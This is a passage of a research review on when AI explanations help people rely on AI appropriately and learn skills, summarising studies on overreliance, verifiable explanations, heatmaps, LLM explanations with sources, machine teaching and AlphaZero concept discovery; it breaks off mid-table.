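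How well people and an AI did together depended largely on which was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

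Neither giving explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to any of this. The researchers suggest that the field should pay less attention to both, but that goes a little too far, because their analysis mostly compares different experiments. These also differ in their tasks, models and participants, which could hide a moderate benefit. The researchers also say they had too few studies to detect whether explanations help only in combination with something else.

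Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, proposed feedback as that missing ingredient. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that people typically made 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and without learning the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. Without it, people can't discover, for example, that a heatmap over the edge of a scan usually means the model is wrong.

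Among conditions with explanations, the results differed sharply. Each g compares the person and AI together with the better of the two alone:

| | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the positive result comes from 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero.

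The measure also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave their workers feedback after every answer, and the workers with explanations did better than the model or people alone. Workers who saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence did just as well, yet in a table like this one the result counts in favour of explanations with feedback.

If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations will be hardest to use well where feedback is slow or unreliable. A radiologist may wait weeks to learn whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and may never find out if the patient moves away. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to assign people at random to get explanations, feedback, both or neither. None of the 74 papers varied feedback in this way.

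## Which explanations reduce misplaced reliance?

Explanations have reduced overreliance in a few experiments, mostly when people could use them to check an answer quickly. Berger and colleagues suggested that a lack of feedback may be one reason most other experiments found no benefit. Researchers have proposed three other reasons: checking the explanation takes too much effort, people can't use the explanation to confirm the answer, or they don't think about the explanation carefully.

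### When checking takes less effort than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose between accepting an AI's answer, checking it and doing the task themselves by weighing the effort of each option against the benefit of being right. The researchers tested this using mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and for some people it also drew its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

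An invented example shows why the size of the maze should matter. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and a person who finds a mistake in its path then solves the maze alone. On average, the person spends the time it takes to check the path plus 0.2 times the time it takes to solve the maze.

| | Small maze, path drawn | Large maze, path drawn | Large maze, path in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the maze alone | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
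| Checking the path | 8 seconds | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Checking, then solving if necessary | 8 + 2 = 10 seconds | 10 + 12 = 22 seconds | 50 + 12 = 62 seconds |

Someone willing to spend up to 30 seconds on each maze would catch the AI's mistakes in a small maze with or without the path. In a large maze, they would check a drawn path but accept the AI's answer if the path was described in words or not given.

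The experiments mostly followed this pattern. In the first, 340 people worked on mazes 10, 25 or 50 squares wide, with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Drawing the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the others. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too, so their account doesn't predict exactly how hard a task has to be for an explanation to help. In the second experiment, some people got the path as a list of steps ("left, up, right"). They followed wrong answers more often than people who saw the path drawn, and about as often as people who saw no path. In a later experiment, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

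Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody followed a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and we can learn little about real systems from it, because a program that can detect that its path crosses a wall should look for another path before showing the user anything.

### When the explanation can settle the answer

An explanation that is easy to check may still leave people unsure whether the AI's answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer.

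Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has a way out. If it says yes and draws a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the path proves the answer. Finding the path might take minutes, but following it takes seconds. However, this check can only confirm a "yes". A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out, and an AI that answers "no" has no path to draw.

Whether highlighted text helps users check an AI's answer depends on the task. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. But suppose an AI labels a film review "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The rest of the review might call the film terrible, so the user has to read all of it to check the label, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

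On this account, an explanation doesn't need to be faithful to be useful. If an AI guesses the exit and finds a path afterwards, the path still proves that the answer is right. Even a very inaccurate AI can help if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies 80% of images correctly alone, and an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's right answers and works out the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

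Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where they could, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three, they did better together, but did just as well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they counted written arguments about trivia questions as verifiable, but not written arguments about logic questions. The pattern would be more convincing if people who didn't know the results had done the sorting.

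The maze experiments suggest that an explanation has to be both conclusive and easy to check to reduce overreliance. A written description of the path through a maze proves as much as a drawn path, but it didn't reduce overreliance. Highlighted words in a review are quick to read but don't prove anything, and they didn't help the workers in Bansal and colleagues' study. For some decisions, no explanation could be conclusive. For instance, whether a defendant will commit another crime depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

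### Making people think first

People can also miss mistakes that are easy to check. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and described the benefits of its suggested replacements. It made mistakes when it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so people could have caught them by comparing the list with the photograph.

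Some people saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. They had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. These were the results for choosing the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong:

| | Advice shown immediately | Designs that prompt thinking | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |
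| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting. Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with these designs and 56% without them. Since the designs helped when the AI was wrong, people must have done about five percentage points worse with them when it was right.

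It is also unclear whether the explanations contributed to the improvement. Everyone who used these designs got an explanation with the advice, so they may have done better only because they had thought about the meal for themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' house-price experiments fit this reading, since showing the model's weights did no harm when people made their own estimates first.

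Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people least liked the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. People rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but were not significantly less willing to use them or less trusting of the AI. People who gave higher ratings for trust or preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But people who trust an AI are more likely to follow it, so this correlation doesn't show that people disliked having to think.

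### Heatmaps that show where to look

The best results for heatmaps come from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. In the second, 113 radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions (areas of abnormal tissue). Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100, where a low score meant a likely defect or lesion, and one group also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas. Neither experiment included a group working without AI.

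| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion, so the rarer group counts equally. The AI alone scored 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays.

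In the factory, the heatmaps helped workers both accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. The radiologists also became more accurate, by 4.7 percentage points, because they raised fewer false alarms. The figures imply that they wrongly reported lesions on about 23% of normal X-rays with heatmaps, compared with 32% without. The heatmaps therefore reduced their underreliance, but there is no sign that they reduced overreliance, since the radiologists rejected fewer wrong predictions with them. The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five images in each experiment, so these results are limited evidence of how well people catch its mistakes.

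Heatmaps suit the factory task because the defect is visible once someone looks in the right place. The workers had about ten seconds per picture, and a heatmap showed them which part of the board to compare with a picture of a faultless one. This comparison takes little expertise, and online workers with no factory experience improved by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the factory workers' 7.7. A lung lesion can be hard to judge even when someone points to it, which may be why the heatmaps didn't help radiologists reject wrong predictions.

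These heatmaps were also more useful than many others because they marked where a board differed from a faultless one. They showed workers the location of a suspected defect, which the score did not, although Senoner and colleagues describe the heatmap as adding no information "from an AI perspective". A plain circle around the suspected defect might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test that.

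As with the maze, the check works better in one direction. A worker can confirm a missing component by looking at the highlighted spot, but a heatmap with nothing highlighted doesn't prove that the whole board is sound.

### Highlights or similar examples?

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared styles of explanation in a bird identification task. Each of 274 people named the species in 12 photographs using reference pictures, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12. One group saw no explanation. The others saw SHAP highlights on the photograph, the two most similar training images, or those two images with highlights.

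| | No explanation | Highlights | Similar images | Similar images with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy after advice | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

No style of explanation was better than advice alone. People who saw similar images were more willing to switch to right advice than people who saw highlights, but they were also more likely than people who saw no explanation to give up a right answer for a wrong one. A bird of the wrong species can look very similar to the one in the photograph, so a similar image can make a wrong suggestion seem convincing.

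In a second task, people guessed the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong, people guessed it much more often from similar images of the species the AI had chosen than from highlights. So an explanation can make an AI's answer easier to predict without helping people judge whether it is right.

This experiment also weakens the case for making people commit to an answer first. Everyone did so here, and explanations still didn't help.

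### Explanations from language models

A language model often gives reasons for its answer without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reasons help people decide when to believe the model. They use "explanation" to mean details that support the answer, whether or not those details describe how the model reached it.

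The 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that was right on half of them. The researchers prepared its responses using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
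| Wrong answers followed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct overall (arithmetic) | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. When the AI gave no sources, explanations raised the rate at which people followed right answers by 11 percentage points and wrong ones by about 5. Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When the AI was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question after seeing the answer alone, but only 27.6% did after seeing an explanation.

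Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. Even with sources alone, people were right only slightly more than half the time. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which also explains why people followed more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer.

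Most people benefited little from the content of the sources, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a source, they correctly answered 37.0% of the questions the AI had got wrong, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to open sources. The links were also real and relevant, and broken or misleading sources would probably help less.

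The evidence on inconsistencies is weaker. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't.

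Kim and colleagues didn't create these contradictions or assign them at random, so the three questions might have differed from the others in more than the contradictions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so we can't tell from the study whether people would also reject a right answer because of a careless slip. Although the contradictions were short and easy to check, people still accepted more than two thirds of the answers that contained them, only slightly less than the 73% of wrong answers they accepted with no explanation.

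Asking an AI more questions doesn't necessarily help either. In a preliminary study, 16 people each answered three questions using ChatGPT however they liked, then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Checking sources looked more useful. People reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in 7 of those they had checked a source.

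### When to expect an explanation to help

An explanation will probably reduce overreliance when the task is slow to do alone and the explanation points to something that quickly settles the answer, such as a sentence from a trusted document or the location of a missing component. Users also need the knowledge to recognise a mistake, and enough time and reason to look for one. If they tend to accept advice without thinking, asking for their own answer first may make them more careful, but they may then reject more good advice too.

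An explanation is unlikely to add much when the user could do the task almost as quickly alone, when the explanation only shows which parts of the input the model gave weight to, or when the answer depends on future events. In these cases, a confidence score that matches the model's real error rate will probably do at least as well. If no reliable score is available, showing the answer alone may be safer than adding a fluent explanation that makes wrong answers more convincing.

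## Can explanations teach people a skill the model has?

In several experiments, novices learned more with explanations than without them, but many of the studies were small and most tested people within minutes of teaching them. The experiments taught skills that human experts already have, such as telling bird species apart or reading a scan. A model can still be useful for teaching these skills, because experts have little time and a program can choose and mark up examples for any number of learners. Teaching experts a skill that only a model has is harder.

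### How to tell whether people have learned

Because teaching succeeds only if people do better once the model is gone, a fair test has four steps:

1. Measure how well each learner does before the teaching.
2. Teach one group with explanations. Give a control group, chosen at random, the same examples and the right answers but no explanations.
3. Remove the model.
4. Test everyone on new cases.

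Without the control group, an improvement might come from practice or from seeing the right answers. The first measurement matters because one group may start out ahead. For learners who improve, researchers often express the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Suppose the group with explanations improves from 70% to 80% and the control group from 60% to 75%. The group with explanations has the higher final score, but the control group achieves more of its possible improvement (0.15/0.40 = 0.375, compared with 0.10/0.30 = 0.33). Random assignment makes such uneven starting scores unlikely only when the groups are large.

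### Choosing good examples

A machine teacher can help even if it explains nothing, simply by choosing which examples to show. Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015), in *Becoming the Expert*, built a program that adapts its choices to each student. It shows an image, asks for the category, and then gives the right answer. From the student's answers so far, it estimates what the student would say about every other image. If an unseen Chinese character has a similarity of 0.6 to one the student called "grass" and 0.2 to one the student called "stem", the estimate is 0.6/0.8 = 75% for "grass". (With many unseen images, the estimates also influence one another.)

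To pick the next image, the program recalculates the estimates for each candidate as if the student had labeled it correctly. It then shows the candidate that would leave the fewest expected mistakes on the remaining images.

Johns and colleagues compared this with four other ways of choosing images. They taught online workers to classify Chinese characters, butterflies, seabed creatures and leaves, with 25 to 35 people for each combination of subject and method.

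| How the program chose images | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Fewest expected mistakes | 73% |
| At random | 67% |
| The image the student was most likely to get wrong | 66% |
| Fewest expected mistakes, in an order fixed beforehand | 64% |
| The most typical image of each category | 58% |

The adaptive program's lead over random images is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0138), but it had no such lead on the leaves. Each leaf category was a genus containing several species, and students tended to learn what one species looked like and ignore the rest. In the last row, students who kept seeing the same typical images did well during the teaching but then failed to recognise less typical ones, which is why the test has to use new cases.

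### Adding heatmaps

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) showed learners a heatmap along with the right answer. They made the heatmaps with class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and always for the correct category, so learners never saw the network's mistakes. After each answer, the screen alternated between the image and the heatmap every half second.

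Their program also chose examples, using a simpler picture of the student. It assumes that a student holds one rule at a time, keeps it while it gives right answers, and otherwise switches at random to another. Each time a rule gives a wrong answer, the program multiplies the chance of the student adopting it by

1 / (1 + e^(α × confidence))

where α reflects how consistently students follow their rules. With α = 0.5, a rule that was wrong with a confidence of 2 keeps only 27% of its weight. The program picks images that should steer students away from bad rules, with a preference for typical images and for heatmaps that highlight a small, clear region.

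About 40 online workers tried each version, with 20 teaching images and 20 new test images.

| Test accuracy | Random images | Random images, heatmaps | Chosen images | Chosen images, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retinal scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

Comparing the first two columns is the cleanest test of explanations, because only the heatmaps differ. The heatmaps raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on the scans and characters but by only 2 on the butterflies. The published averages have no margins of error, so the butterfly result could easily be noise. The scans probably suited heatmaps well, since they were all aligned the same way and the signs of disease were in a definite place.

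The worst result in the table came from combining heatmaps with chosen images of Chinese characters. Everyone in that group saw the same sequence of images, and nearly all of them got the fourth, an oddly written character, wrong. The program had used a network's activations to judge which characters looked alike. When Mac Aodha and colleagues used similarity judgements from people instead, and rated the clarity of the heatmaps by hand, accuracy rose to 65.4%. A machine teacher therefore needs a reasonable model of how its students see things, as well as knowledge of the subject.

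### Showing what separates two categories

A heatmap for one bird may highlight its crown, neck and beak, although a similar species has the same crown and neck. Someone learning to tell the two apart needs to know that the beak is what differs. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, find such differences by swapping parts between two photographs:

1. Take the photograph to explain, which the network labels as species A, and another that it labels as species B.
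2. Use the network to turn each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with 512 numbers describing what appears at each one.
3. Replace the numbers at one position in the first grid with those from one position in the second, and record the network's probability for species B. Do this for all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of positions.
4. Keep the swap that raises the probability most, and highlight the two regions in the photographs.
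5. If the network still prefers species A, look for another swap among the remaining positions.

Changing the model's answer to a similar species took 5.3 swaps on average, and changing it to a random species took 7.4. The swapped regions were nearly always on the bird, but they covered the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time. In one case, the method replaced a bird's head with the other bird's long legs, which would not help a learner compare their heads.

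Goyal and colleagues tested the method as a teaching aid on 26 graduate students of machine learning. In each session, a student learned two bird species from 9 training examples and then classified 5 new photographs from memory. In one version of the lesson, students who answered wrongly during training were told only that they were wrong, which revealed the right answer because there were two options. The other versions also showed them a Grad-CAM heatmap or the counterfactual explanation.

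| Feedback after a wrong answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.09% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.29% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 78.77% |

The lead of 7.7 percentage points for counterfactual explanations over no explanation is about 0.4 of a photograph per session. The paper calls the difference significant at a confidence level of 87%, which means a difference this large would occur about 13% of the time if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually require 5% or less. The confidence level for the comparison with Grad-CAM was 51%, so the study gives almost no reason to prefer counterfactual explanations to heatmaps.

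In another study, nine people who knew nothing about machine learning scored 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactual ones. This is consistent with the earlier findings, but nine people are too few for the result to be conclusive.

The design could have hidden a real benefit, because students saw an explanation only when they made a mistake, so those who made few mistakes got little extra teaching. It could also have made the explanations seem more helpful than they were, because the paper describes no test before the teaching, and the counterfactual feedback compares two photographs, which may have given students another example to study. The results suggest a benefit worth testing in a larger experiment.

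More recent methods generate a new picture, which avoids comparing mismatched parts, such as a head with legs. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) alters a photograph so that it changes category but still recognisably shows the same individual. A learner can watch a butterfly turn into another species and see a vein appear on its wing. According to a review reproduced in *PRAIB* (2026), a study of how reviewers use AI, people who trained with these pictures did significantly better on the test than people who trained with unpaired photographs. The review describes groups of only ten people, and the pictures showed butterflies and black holes.

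### Learning while getting help

Most people who use AI at work are trying to finish a task, and any learning is a side effect. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether explanations produce such learning. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each fact they could learn came up in three questions. The first measured what they already knew, the second came with help or feedback, and the third measured what they had learned.

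The explanations were short facts, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". Two control conditions gave no help beforehand, but told people afterwards whether they were right, with or without the explanation. A simulated AI gave its help in a different way in each of three experiments. These were the average gains from the first question to the last:

| What the AI gave | Feedback only | Feedback with explanation | Help from the AI |
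|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.189 | 0.325 | 0.206 |
| The same, after the person's own first answer | 0.157 | 0.354 | 0.121 |
| Explanation only | 0.138 | 0.320 | 0.342 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time. But when the AI recommended an answer, people learned no more than they did from feedback alone, even though the explanation contained the fact they needed. When they saw only the explanation, they had to work out which meal it favoured, and they learned about as much as they did from feedback with an explanation. The result held when the researchers repeated the third experiment with new participants.

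The second row is surprising because answering first was one design that reduced overreliance in the earlier experiment with photographs of meals, yet here it produced no extra learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have thought harder about their own knowledge without absorbing the AI's. People may also pay more attention to an explanation that comes with a definite verdict than to one from an AI they know can be wrong.

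The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments didn't test whether people who learn from explanations alone might also learn false facts when the AI is wrong. The explanations were facts about food, not accounts of how a model reached its answer, so a heatmap might not have the same effect.

Changing the content of an explanation may let an AI show a recommendation and still teach. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used one model to recommend an exercise for someone and another to predict what a typical person would choose. The explanation covered only the differences between the two choices. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's own later decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. Contrasting the recommendation with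 a random alternative seemed to work less well, but that difference was only marginally significant. Gajos and Mamykina's explanations also focused on the difference between the two options, so a contrast alone doesn't guarantee learning.

### Medical trainees after the AI is gone

Medical training is an obvious use for machine teaching, but few studies in this area isolate the effect of explanations. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a randomised study of 12 trainee radiologists learning to read ultrasound images. Those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The review concludes that such a tool can approach the effectiveness of expert teaching, but a study of 12 people split into three groups is weak evidence for this.

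He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, ran two much larger experiments with 576 medical novices at a teaching hospital in China. Everyone heard a lecture on diagnosing lung cancer from CT scans and attended a workshop on ten real cases, then judged 30 new scans. The full version of the AI outlined the suspicious spot, estimated the probability of cancer, and listed seven features such as the spot's volume and density. These were the results on scans that the novices judged without AI:

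| Experiment | When novices had AI | Accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Never | 67.8% |
| First | During the workshop | 71.0% |
| Second | Never | 77.8% |
| Second | During the workshop, without the list of features | 82.4% |
| Second | For the first 15 test scans | 87.7% |

People who trained with AI therefore became better at the task on their own than the groups without AI, and all the differences were statistically significant. It is less clear that the explanations were responsible. No group in either experiment got the AI's answers without the outline, and neither experiment included both the full and reduced versions of the workshop. The gain was 4.7 percentage points without the list of features and 3.2 with it, although He and colleagues write that removing the list may have weakened the effect. The figures give no sign that the list helped, but they don't show that it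 did harm, because they come from different people and different sets of scans.

In the first experiment, the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Novices who had trained with AI found 74.7% of the cancers, compared with 78.8% for those who hadn't. That difference could be due to chance, but a hospital would want to check that the training doesn't make doctors miss more cancers before adopting it.

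The largest gain came from using the AI on real test scans, with its recommendation and the supporting details in view. This seems to conflict with Gajos and Mamykina's results, but the novices had 15 scans in a row to learn from, and prizes for the best performers gave them a reason to think. They also disagreed with the AI on 75.6% of the scans it got wrong and 13.8% of those it got right, so they weren't simply copying it.

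He and colleagues contrast this with recent studies in which people's skills declined after using AI. School students who got complete solutions to mathematics problems from a chatbot did worse once they lost access to it. In another study, the decline was mainly among people who had asked for direct answers. A medical novice with an AI still has to look at the scan, while a student can copy a solution without reading the problem.

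Teaching everyone from the same model can also lead them to make the same mistakes. If three novices from the first experiment's AI workshop had made their errors independently, a majority vote would have been right 79.7% of the time. It was right 73.3% of the time, because they tended to misjudge the same scans. This shortfall of 6.4 percentage points was slightly larger than the 5.1 points for novices who had never used the AI, so a second opinion from a colleague with the same training would be a little less useful than it seems.

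## Can experts learn what only the machine knew?

Experts can probably learn some new ideas from a machine that outplays them, but nobody has shown that they need explanations to do it. The most direct evidence comes from chess. Four of the world's top players studied positions that researchers had selected using the internal activations of the program AlphaZero, and afterwards chose AlphaZero's move more often. However, the study was very small and had no control group. Go players have also improved since 2017 by studying programs that show strong moves without giving reasons.

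### Familiar concepts in a self-taught program

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose the move that looks best.

People would have little hope of learning from the network if it contained nothing they recognised. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for known chess concepts by training linear probes to predict them from the network's activations. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to an overall evaluation of the position. The probes predicted many of them well, and often did better with the activations than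 with the raw description of the board, so the network had computed something relevant to those concepts.

The concepts also became important in an order familiar to chess teachers. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who would win depended mostly on material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became good predictors of the estimate only later.

McGrath and colleagues caution that probes measure correlation, so a concept might be readable from the activations without affecting AlphaZero's moves. The match with human concepts was also incomplete. Some of the mismatch could be noise, but some could reflect chess knowledge that people don't have.

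### Searching for concepts that have no name

People usually make a concept vector from examples of the concept, which they can't collect if nobody knows the concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero's own choices instead. AlphaZero's search compares many possible lines of play and selects one. If there is a reason for that choice, some direction in AlphaZero's activations may distinguish the selected line from the others.

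Let zₜ⁺ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ the activations after t moves of a rejected line. The researchers looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Here T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in v. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, so the vector uses only a few activations. A vector of all zeros would meet the conditions as written, so a working program must also require some margin between the two lines.

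In an invented example, a network has three activations and the margin is 1. The chosen line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 0, 1) after one move and (2, 1, −1) after two. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which puts the chosen line ahead by exactly 1 after each move. The third activation has zero weight because it is higher for the chosen line after one move but higher for the rejected line after two.

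A single comparison could produce a vector that mixes several reasons, so the researchers also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branched off later. Some plans are meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might be arbitrary.

They also needed positions where advanced knowledge was likely to matter, so they took ones from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By the standard formula, the stronger version would score about 61% of the points against the weaker one.

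### Keeping what is teachable and new

The search produced many vectors that applied to only one position or matched ideas people already had, so the researchers used two filters to remove them.

For the first filter, teachability, the researchers found more positions, which they called prototypes, in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that agreed with the final version's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this student network on some of the prototypes to match the final network's move probabilities, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

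As a control, other student networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less on the concept than the students trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of training by self-play.

The second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. The researchers fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from k directions of each kind:

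novelty = min_β ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The uᵢʰ are directions from human games, the uᵢᵃ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that give the closest match. The first term is the error with human directions, and the second is the error with AlphaZero's. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0), and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). With one direction each, the errors are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

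A positive score is weaker evidence of novelty than it sounds. In the example, the human direction still accounts for 36% of the vector, so the idea is partly present in human games. The score also reflects what people play rather than what they know. A grandmaster might understand a plan but avoid it because one slip would lose the game.

In a position that illustrates one of the surviving concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacked an enemy knight's square with the bishop, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still stand better. Without the pawn move, White would be losing.

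Schut and colleagues wrote the description of this concept themselves, because their method produces a vector and a set of positions but no words. In a second position for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They also linked the concept to known ones, such as control of space, but this gives only a rough idea of its meaning.

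### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom held or had held a world championship title. The experiment had three phases:

1. The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles made from the prototypes.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never labelled them by concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

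| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
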